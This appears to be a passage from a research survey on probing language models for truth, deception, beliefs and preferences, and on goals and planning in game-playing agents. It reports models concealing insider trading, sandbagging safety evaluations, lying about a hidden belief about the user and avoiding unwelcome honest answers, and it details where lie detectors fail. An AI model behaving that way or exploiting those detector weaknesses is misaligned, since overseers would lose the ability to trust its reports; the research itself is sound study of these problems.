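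In the larger models, the direction also worked on new subjects. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. In the version of LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the version with 70 billion the direction was the same for both.

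Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model used the direction. They asked it to label statements about Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE, and added the direction to its activations for false statements or subtracted it for true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled a false statement TRUE as confidently as it would a true one, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found using statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for shifting false statements towards TRUE and 0.97 for shifting true ones towards FALSE. A direction found by logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, classified these statements about equally well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

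The direction for likely text, used as a control, classified statements badly but still scored 0.70 and 0.54. This may be because truth and likelihood almost coincide for the Spanish statements, but Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain it.

### True, widely believed or said by someone reliable

Truth and common belief coincide on almost any statement that people can label confidently, and Marks and Tegmark say that their data cannot separate the two. Separating them would require many true statements that hardly anyone believes but that the model represents as true.

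Consistency also cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what is both true and commonly believed. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probabilities that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and that it is "false or not commonly believed" must add up to 1, just as they must for "true" and "false".

The way models learn about truth may make truth harder to separate from a speaker's reliability. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer that acquires a truth direction, and explained why. In their training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside other false ones, so a network that registers whether the text so far is accurate can predict the rest better. The network memorised individual facts quickly and only later learned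 to separate true from false. The researchers also found signs of the same pattern in ordinary language models.

This gives a good reason to expect truth directions in models trained only to predict text. But the best prediction depends on the kind of text. Predicting a conspiracy theorist's blog requires estimating what the writer would assert next, and a direction learned for this purpose might follow the writer's views instead of the facts.

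### Whose belief a probe reads

Representing what each person believes can also help a model predict text about people. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for such representations in Mistral-7B-Instruct using short stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague secretly replaces the oat milk with almond milk. "The jug contains almond milk" is then true for an observer who knows everything in the story, but false for Noor. In another version, Noor sees the swap, so the statement is true for both.

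Linear probes could read the observer's view from many of the model's attention heads. They could not read the character's view from most heads, but they read it with more than 80 per cent accuracy from a group in the middle layers. They could read both views from some heads. The researchers then changed the model's activations by adding a direction representing "true for the character, false for the observer". The model's accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs rose from 33 to 66 per cent, while its accuracy on questions about characters with true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 per cent. Adding a random direction, or the direction for the character's view alone, had no effect.

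A model can represent two views of the same fact at once, and the combined representation affects its answers. Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's view as the model's own belief, but this is more doubtful. The observer's view covers what happens in the story, and a reader can follow where the almond milk went in a story about Noor without believing that Noor exists. To isolate the model's own view, a probe would have to distinguish what the character believes, what is true in the story and what is true in the world.

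Tests on role-play suggest that current probes often fail to detect when a model says something false. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 human-reviewed answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality. Many of the probes failed to flag the false answers reliably, and they did especially badly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. That comparison is fairer because if only the false answers come from a conspiracy theorist, for example, a probe can succeed by detecting the character instead of the falsehood.

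### Probes for deception

Since 2025, much of this work has been on deception instead of truth. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using pairs of honest and dishonest responses. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested the probes on situations outside the training data, including ones where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations, and logistic regression did best.

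The probe was reported to catch at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe's detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent.

The 1 per cent false alarm rate may matter more than this correction. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. The corrected probe would catch about 73 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 7 per cent of its alarms would be right. At the original detection rate, 9 per cent would be right. The probe could select responses for closer examination, but an alarm would be weak evidence that a given response was deceptive.

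Models can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can do this reliably. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag such deception, because every sentence would be true. A probe trained on dishonest responses has a different problem: it may detect something other than a conflict between what the model says and what it believes, such as an instruction to mislead.

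Sparse autoencoders have not provided a ready-made alternative. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025), a preliminary study, used a game that rewarded lying and found that dictionary entries automatically labelled as deception were rarely active when models lied. Steering with more than 100 of these entries did not stop the lying. In an insider-trading scenario, the overall pattern of unlabelled entries did separate deceptive responses from compliant ones, so the entries contained information about deception that the labels missed.

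Probes should also detect lies better than asking the model whether its statements are true. Anthropic had models, some of them trained to lie, classify their own statements as truthful or not. On average, this method rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement 82 per cent of the time. The best technique, which used a model given extra training in honesty, raised this to 88 per cent. A more careful liar might defend its lies when asked to classify them, which these models had not learned to do.

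### Liars whose beliefs researchers can check

A model trained to say that the sky is green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe this or may just produce the words in response to certain questions. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. If a lie detector fails on such a model, the reason may be that the model was not lying.

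They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on two versions of Qwen with 27 billion weights, that show their beliefs while reasoning. One has a secret belief that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that it should use the feminine form, *allée*, and does so. When asked whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information. The belief also affected its behaviour on tasks outside its training, which is better evidence of the belief than the reasoning alone.

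Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors. One is a separate language model that reads the tested model's reasoning. Another uses the probabilities the tested model gives to "yes" and "no" in reply to follow-up questions. The other two are the Apollo probe and a new probe called Did-You-Lie, which was trained on conversations that include a follow-up question about lying. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

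| Detector | Lies that models were trained to tell |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe and answer probabilities | 0.50–0.52 |

The three detectors that do not read the reasoning had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that the same base models told because a prompt instructed or pressured them to. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, detection of prompted lies tended to improve as models became more capable, so model size is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The detectors seem to detect lying under instruction, and much of what they detect is missing when training has made the lie habitual.

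The judge's score overstates its ability, because the researchers had selected models that revealed their beliefs in their reasoning. They acknowledge that this problem is hard to avoid. Proving that a model is lying already requires a way to detect the lie, so every test leaves out models whose lies nobody can detect.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes. They think detectors could still plausibly serve as one auditing tool among several, since even a signal of general misbehaviour can help an auditor decide where to look. Probes also need little computation. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues built one for high-stakes conversations that rivalled specially trained language models while using as little as a millionth of the computing power.

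### The best probe against the four conditions

On these results, Did-You-Lie is the best current probe for lies that come from training. It reads beliefs only indirectly. If the model denies knowing the user's gender and the probe classifies the denial as a lie, the decoded belief is that the model does know. The probe can therefore be judged by Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

The probe partly meets the accuracy condition. It works fairly well on prompted lies about trivia questions that the models had already shown they could answer correctly. It scores 0.65 on trained lies, so it would be wrong about one time in three if lies and honest answers were equally common.

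**Coherence.** A detection rate does not show whether the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another. The best evidence that they are comes from the older truth directions, which worked well on negated sentences in large models once the training data included some. A two-way probe also has to label a statement true or false even when the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two categories, which could avoid attributing a belief to the model where it has none.

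**Uniformity.** The probe does worst on this criterion, which requires one decoding scheme to work everywhere. It loses much of its accuracy when the model lies because of its training instead of a prompt. The role-play results suggest that other probes have a similar weakness when the speaker changes.

A probe may give accurate verdicts without reading anything the model uses as a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. Someone could forecast prices accurately by reversing his predictions, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. Did-You-Lie has a further difficulty, because its follow-up question comes after the model's answer and might create the state that the probe reads. Marks and Tegmark's intervention is better evidence of use, but it changed only whether the model labelled a sentence TRUE or FALSE.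 A belief should also affect decisions that do not mention truth, such as whether to recommend an umbrella or a newspaper for the rain.

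## Beliefs and preferences inferred from choices

If a doctor thinks a patient probably has kidney disease, she should be willing to order a test, tell a colleague that the disease is likely and accept a bet on it at good odds. Smolin and Wilder tested whether language models' decisions were consistent in this way. Without examining activations, they asked whether a single hidden number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the model's answers to 16 different questions about that case.

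The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, where a few players, the werewolves, secretly work against the rest, and the unknown fact is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment, and the unknown fact is whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

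Three of the 16 questions asked how likely the fact was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve consisted of four decisions, each put in three ways. These three instructions are equivalent for anyone who wants the best result on average:

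- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as a needless screening.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

If the probability of disease is *z*, the average gain from the bet is 4*z* − (1 − *z*), or 5*z* − 1, which is positive when *z* is above 0.2.

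### From belief to choice

For each yes-or-no question, Smolin and Wilder link the hidden number *z* to the chance that the model says yes:

logit(Pr(yes)) = α + β logit(*z*)

Here logit(*p*) means ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which turns a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. Each question has its own constants α and β, which are the same for every case. The model's answer is equally likely to be yes or no when logit(*z*) equals −α/β. A larger β makes its answers change more abruptly around that point.

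Suppose that *z* is 0.25 for some patient, and that the model's tipping point for each bet is exactly the break-even probability. The formula then gives these chances of accepting:

| Points gained for each point risked | Break-even probability | Chance of accepting, β = 2 | Chance of accepting, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 98% | over 99% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | over 99% |
| 4 | 20% | 64% | 95% |
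| 2 | 33.3% | 31% | 2% |

The more capable models behaved more like the last column, with a fairly sharp threshold, while the weaker ones wavered.

In the experiment, the researchers estimate the constants from one set of cases. For a new case, they infer *z* from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others. If a model accepts the first three bets and declines the last, its *z* is probably between 0.2 and 0.33. If so, it should give a probability in that range when asked for one, and screen the patient when the instructed threshold is 10 per cent.

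The researchers require β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any behaviour, with its first decimal digit determining the answer to one question, its second digit the answer to the next, and so on. Such a number would fit the answers perfectly without explaining them, like the unrestricted alignment maps for small networks. The restriction is also needed to interpret *z* as the probability of disease. The average gain from a bet on the disease rises steadily with that probability, so a model that accepted the bet at a *z* of 0.3 and declined it at 0.6 would not be treating *z* as the probability.

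### How well one number predicts

The main tests used the answers to the three probability questions to predict all 13 decisions, and used the decisions to predict those answers. The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, it was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the hidden number explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower on both measures. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the results.

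Smolin and Wilder then tested the formula on kinds of question they had not used to estimate the constants. They fitted it on two of the three framings and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, or held out a framing and a domain together. For the best models, the predictions still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. The predictions lost considerably more accuracy for weaker models. These models also tended to need a higher probability to place a bet than to make the equivalent decision, as a risk-averse person might.

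There is mild evidence that *z* is a belief and not only an acceptance. Acceptances shift with the stakes, but here one value of *z* still predicted the answers as the relative severity of a missed diagnosis varied from 2 to 19. The evidence is only mild because the stakes were imaginary.

Simply asking the best models for the probability as a number gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power, above chance, of inferring *z* from all the other answers. Asking a capable model directly is therefore apparently a good way to find out what it believes about a patient, provided that it has no incentive to give a misleading answer.

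Every prompt also told the model to give its reasoning before its answer, so a capable model can write down an estimate of 25 per cent and compare it with the threshold in the instructions. If it does, the number that predicts its decisions is in the text it has written, and the experiment shows that it arrives at similar estimates each time. The model may form the belief while answering instead of holding it beforehand.

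### Whose beliefs they are

Smolin and Wilder examined this in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about 30 cases per domain, five separate times per case, without committing to a number. They then had the model continue each piece of reasoning five times and give a probability each time.

About half of the variation among the 25 answers about a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced. If the reasoning made no difference, the answers would vary as much within each group of five as between groups. Two copies of a model with the same weights and the same transcript might, for example, produce different reasoning and so disagree about whether to suspect a player.

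The copies still had a good deal in common. The *z* inferred from answers that followed one piece of reasoning predicted answers that followed a different piece better than chance, though usually less well than it predicted answers that followed the same piece. The weights seem to give the model a starting opinion that each conversation then develops. So an investigator who questions a fresh copy of a model gets imperfect evidence of what another copy believed when it made a decision.

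### Utilities from forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to preferences. The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models answered "A" or "B" to say which they preferred. For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times and averaged over both orders of the options.

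They then gave every outcome *x* a utility with an average μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

Pr(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the average utility is 1.2 for the fall in poverty and 0.2 for the kayak, and both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose the fall in poverty 84 per cent of the time.

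Such utilities would not fit a model that answered at random. It would prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, or the reverse, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest models. The utilities also predicted choices better as models became more capable. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

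The most widely discussed results were exchange rates. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve showing how utility grows with the number of lives saved, then compared the numbers at which two curves reach the same utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Its choices also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may answer that it does not prefer one country's people to another's.

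### Reworded and reordered questions

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o and let it answer on a scale. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some of the 11 countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, the model chose neutral in 100 per cent of the comparisons.

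This makes the exchange rates much less alarming. A ranking that appears only when the neutral option is missing could just be how the model breaks ties, with no influence on anything it does when it can treat people equally. This doesn't prove that the model values all lives equally, because a prejudiced person would probably choose the neutral answer too.

The two teams also disagree about how much the wording matters. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels of the options and placed the questions after long passages about software. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated throughout. The correlation stayed above 0.99 when the team changed how randomly the models sampled their answers. Khan and colleagues gave opinion surveys to five models, and reversed the order of the answers or asked for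 words instead of numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people take the same surveys.

Order also affected the models in *Utility Engineering*. When they had no strong preference, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of which outcome was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and they average over both orders, so a model that always picks "A" counts as choosing each outcome half the time. The utilities predicted new choices better after this adjustment. That supports their interpretation, but averaging would also improve the predictions if the habit were a meaningless bias.

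### One ranking or several

A stricter test of consistency measures how often a model chooses each option. Suppose it chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time. If its choices follow a single ranking, with random noise that affects every option in the same way, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this test to seven open models. The models compared jokes, city populations and radioactive half-lives, and chose whom a runaway car should hit. In nearly every case, they broke the rule more often than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred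 to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

Choices that break the 80 per cent rule do not by themselves refute the utilities in *Utility Engineering*, because its formula allows the noise to differ between outcomes. If C's utility is very uncertain, the model might choose A over C only 60 per cent of the time. But the formula cannot produce a full circle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average utility must be chosen more than half the time.

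Chawla and colleagues could often predict new choices better by assuming that a model switches between several consistent rankings. The effective number of rankings was between one and about five, depending on the model and the subject. They stress that models only behave as if they had several rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism. Circular preferences were much rarer in *Utility Engineering*, possibly because Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small models and because similar jokes are harder to rank than options as different as a kayak and a fall in world poverty.

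*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models respond coherently to the economic content of a choice, but that features that should be irrelevant also affect what they choose. The method can detect a real preference: when the researchers trained an open model to have a known level of risk aversion, their estimate closely matched that level on new choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that allowing for decision errors and unintended preferences generally improves predictions of new choices.

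Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. The difference between the prices of two items should equal the payment that would make the person willing to swap one for the other. The estimates departed from this rule so much that no single utility function could summarise them accurately. These were judgments about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

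### Choices with consequences

Choosing a kayak in a questionnaire has no consequences for a language model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models chose more consistently, which supports *Utility Engineering* with a better method, although several models again showed a large bias towards options in one position.

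A preference can guide a choice between tasks without motivating the model to do anything else. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted utilities for seven models. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices, so the preferences were very coherent by the usual standard. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. If the utilities worked as goals, the models should have written better when the prize was an outcome they had ranked highly.

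| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the expected text |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked prize instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |

The judges were also language models, and were not told which prompt had produced which text. The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance. The models being tested could evidently write better when told to, so they were not already at their limit. They also wrote worse when the prize was harmful, so the prize had some effect on their writing.

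Many of the prizes were lives saved in different countries or religious groups. A decent person would try equally hard for any of these, but harder than for no prize at all. The models tried no harder for them than for nothing. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The fitted utilities therefore predict some behaviour beyond questionnaire answers, but they fall well short of goals that steer behaviour across changing circumstances.

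### From prediction to an inner state

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal counterpart to the utilities fitted to a model's choices. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between tasks, fitted a utility to each task and trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

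They then added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. The chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, depending on which task they added the direction for. A random direction of the same size had no effect. By default, harmless tasks scored higher along the probe's direction than harmful ones, but when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the harmful ones scored higher. Scores from a probe trained on a separate model's representation of the same text did not reverse, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the reversal.

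In this case, the behavioural and internal evidence agree. The model's preference for a task corresponds to an internal direction that researchers can decode and change, though the preference is specific to the role the model is playing. The same direction also separated true statements from false ones, so some truth probes may be detecting which statements the model prefers to make rather than which are true.

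Smolin and Wilder's *z* has no such counterpart yet, and their results alone don't require one. A spreadsheet could estimate the risk of kidney disease from a patient's age and medical history, then compare it with whatever threshold the user enters. It would pass all their tests on kidney disease, but few people would say it believes anything about the patient. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

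An interpretationist can reply that having a belief is just being predictable in this way, and that the spreadsheet seems a poor candidate only because it does so little. A language model can also discuss the patient, revise its estimate when it is given a new symptom and explain the risk to a relative. If one degree of belief predicted all of that, it would be hard to say what more a belief required. The reply is reasonable, but it bases the claim about belief on a much wider range of behaviour than answers to 16 fixed-format questions. Interpretationism can also count against attributing mental states, since it makes Zhou and Ackerman's results direct evidence that the models do not want the outcomes they rank highly, at least not in the way that people want things.

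The difference between predicting a model's answers and identifying its inner state matters most when the model is concealing something. A model that consistently pretended not to know a fact would give coherent answers to all 16 questions, and *z* would describe the pretence. Cooney and colleagues trained models to conceal a belief about the user's gender, but the models revealed it in an unrelated task, a translation into French. Including such indirect tasks would help the behavioural method detect concealment, but only if the investigator thought of the right ones.

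An experiment could connect the two kinds of evidence for belief, as Gilg and colleagues did for preference. Researchers would train a probe to predict *z* from the activations at the end of a patient's profile, before the model has reasoned or seen a question, and then shift the activations along the probe's direction. If the model uses a single internal estimate, its stated probability and the thresholds at which it will take bets and order screenings should all rise by the amounts the formula predicts. If only the stated probability changed, the direction would control only how the model talks about risk, and the coherence of its decisions would need another explanation.

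## Goals and plans in maze and Sokoban agents

The language models in the previous section preferred some outcomes to others but did not try harder to bring them about. Agents trained to play games seem a better place to look for goals, because training rewards them for reaching a particular result. Goals are still harder to find than features. A researcher can check a supposed cat detector by showing the network pictures with and without cats. An agent's success at its training task does not show what its goal is, or even that it has one, because a habit can produce the same behaviour. A mouse that always finds cheese in the top right corner of a maze might be seeking the cheese or the corner, or might just go up and right wherever it can. A goal, as defined here, steers behaviour towards an outcome across changing circumstances, so the researcher has to change the circumstances and see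 where the mouse goes.

### Moving the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on several simple video games using reinforcement learning, in which a network acts by trial and error and training adjusts its weights so that it earns more reward. In one game, a simulated mouse earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the top right corner of a randomly generated maze. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it used that skill to reach the wrong place. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

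In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent has to dodge enemies and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Further tests favoured the simpler explanation that the agent was moving right, rather than heading for the wall at the end. That is closer to a habit than a goal, because moving right doesn't require the agent to represent a destination. The part of the agent that estimates future reward had instead learned to associate reward with a location.

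More varied training helped. The CoinRun agent missed the coin much less often when just 2 per cent of its training levels had a randomly placed one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over only the last 20 per cent of the level. The mouse needed more variety, and kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

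Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for telling goals from habits. It compares how probable the agent's route is if the agent is optimising some reward with how probable it is if the agent follows a fixed rule that optimises nothing. Suppose a route passes ten junctions, each with two ways to go. If every combination of turns is an equally likely habit, the route has a probability of 1/1,024. If the agent always takes the shortest path to one of 20 equally likely destinations, the probability is 1/20. The route is therefore about 51 times more probable under the goal explanation.

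The result depends on which habits seem plausible beforehand. If "go up or right wherever possible" has a prior probability of 10 per cent and fits the route, the habit explanation gives the route a probability of at least 10 per cent, and the evidence favours it. More mazes would help settle this, because a mouse with this habit gets stuck in dead ends.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

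The corner-seeking mouse presumably has an internal representation of where to go. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for it in one of Langosco's networks, which has 3.5 million weights, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During that network's training, the cheese could appear anywhere in a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

The researchers first examined the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when these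 distances were short.

The network is convolutional, which means it applies the same small computation at every position in the image. Its activations therefore form grids, called channels, each laid out like a map of the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. By looking at them, the researchers found 11 that were strongly active where the cheese was.

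To test these channels, they replaced the activations with ones recorded in a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The second figure would be about zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so that label is roughly right but incomplete.

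The researchers then set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. To measure how reliably they could redirect it, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step towards a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are average probabilities per step, not the share of attempts that succeeded. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would complete ten steps without a mistake only about 3 per cent of the time, although it can recover from some mistakes.

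The edits worked best for squares near the route from the mouse's starting point to the top right corner, and less well further away. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse still went to the top right in most examples. Real cheese on a square also attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

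### One goal or several drives

Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals, and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues. The best evidence is that they could separately change its attraction to the cheese and its attraction to the top-right corner. They calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector during a run made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, using a version of the maze whose path reached further into the corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go there, and both effects occurred when they applied the two changes together.

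Each vector worked in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese vector weakened the mouse's attraction to cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse keener on cheese. Adding the top-right vector strengthened the mouse's attraction to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse avoid the corner.

A single goal could also explain much of this behaviour. Someone who likes both the cinema and the beach may choose whichever is closer, and we could describe this as two competing desires or as one overall preference that takes distance into account. The two descriptions lead to slightly different predictions for the mouse. An agent making the best trade-off should consider the number of steps to the cheese but not the straight-line distance, because it can't walk through walls. Straight-line distance did seem to matter, as it would if seeing cheese nearby triggered a drive to fetch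 it. But leaving it out lowers prediction accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, and the researchers are cautious about this finding.

The edits to the cheese channels could also have worked by changing the mouse's beliefs about where the cheese was. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and the vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. This suggests that the vector affects whether the mouse detects cheese at a certain place, not how much it wants cheese. Similarly, the single edited activation may have made the network register cheese where there was none, much as flipping a disc gave the Othello network a false board. A mouse that wanted cheese as much as before would then go to the wrong square because it had a false belief. It is safer to say that the channels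 represent the location of the cheese than to call them goal representations, as Mini and colleagues do.

### Plans in Sokoban

A mouse attracted to nearby cheese doesn't need to think ahead, but Sokoban is difficult to play without planning. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push against a wall can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a type of agent that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent is a recurrent network, so it carries activations from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Nothing in its design simulates the game, so if it predicts the effects of its moves, it must have learned to do so.

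The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the square's 32 activations in one layer. These probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board, so they were not just computing good moves. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

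The network built and revised these routes as it computed. It extended several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, it first represented a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box's route to a different target.

To find out whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the probe's vector for moving along the long route to the activations for the first square of that route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The ranges in the table cover the three layers.

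| Route changed | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

These were simple, handmade levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used difficult standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their box probe correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps in advance. When they edited the activations to send a box in a specific new direction, it went that way 49.3 per cent of the time. The agent often seemed to resist pushes that would get a box stuck, so they also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5 per cent of the time. Edits to the agent's own route succeeded much less often, at 7.1 and 20.7 per cent on the same two measures.

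### Time to think

If the agent plans, extra time should improve its plans. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five moves of a level, which gave it 15 more ticks of computation, and the plans they decoded predicted its later behaviour increasingly well. The ability to use extra time appeared at about the same point in training as the plans. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six such thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. On levels the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them.

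The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every move slightly reduces its reward. Most of this circling seems to give it time to think. Its plans are worse than usual at the start of these circles and improve faster than usual during them. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles. The researchers also made the agent stand still for as long as it would have spent circling. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then made the same moves as it would have made after circling, for at least the next 30 steps.

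### How the network builds a plan

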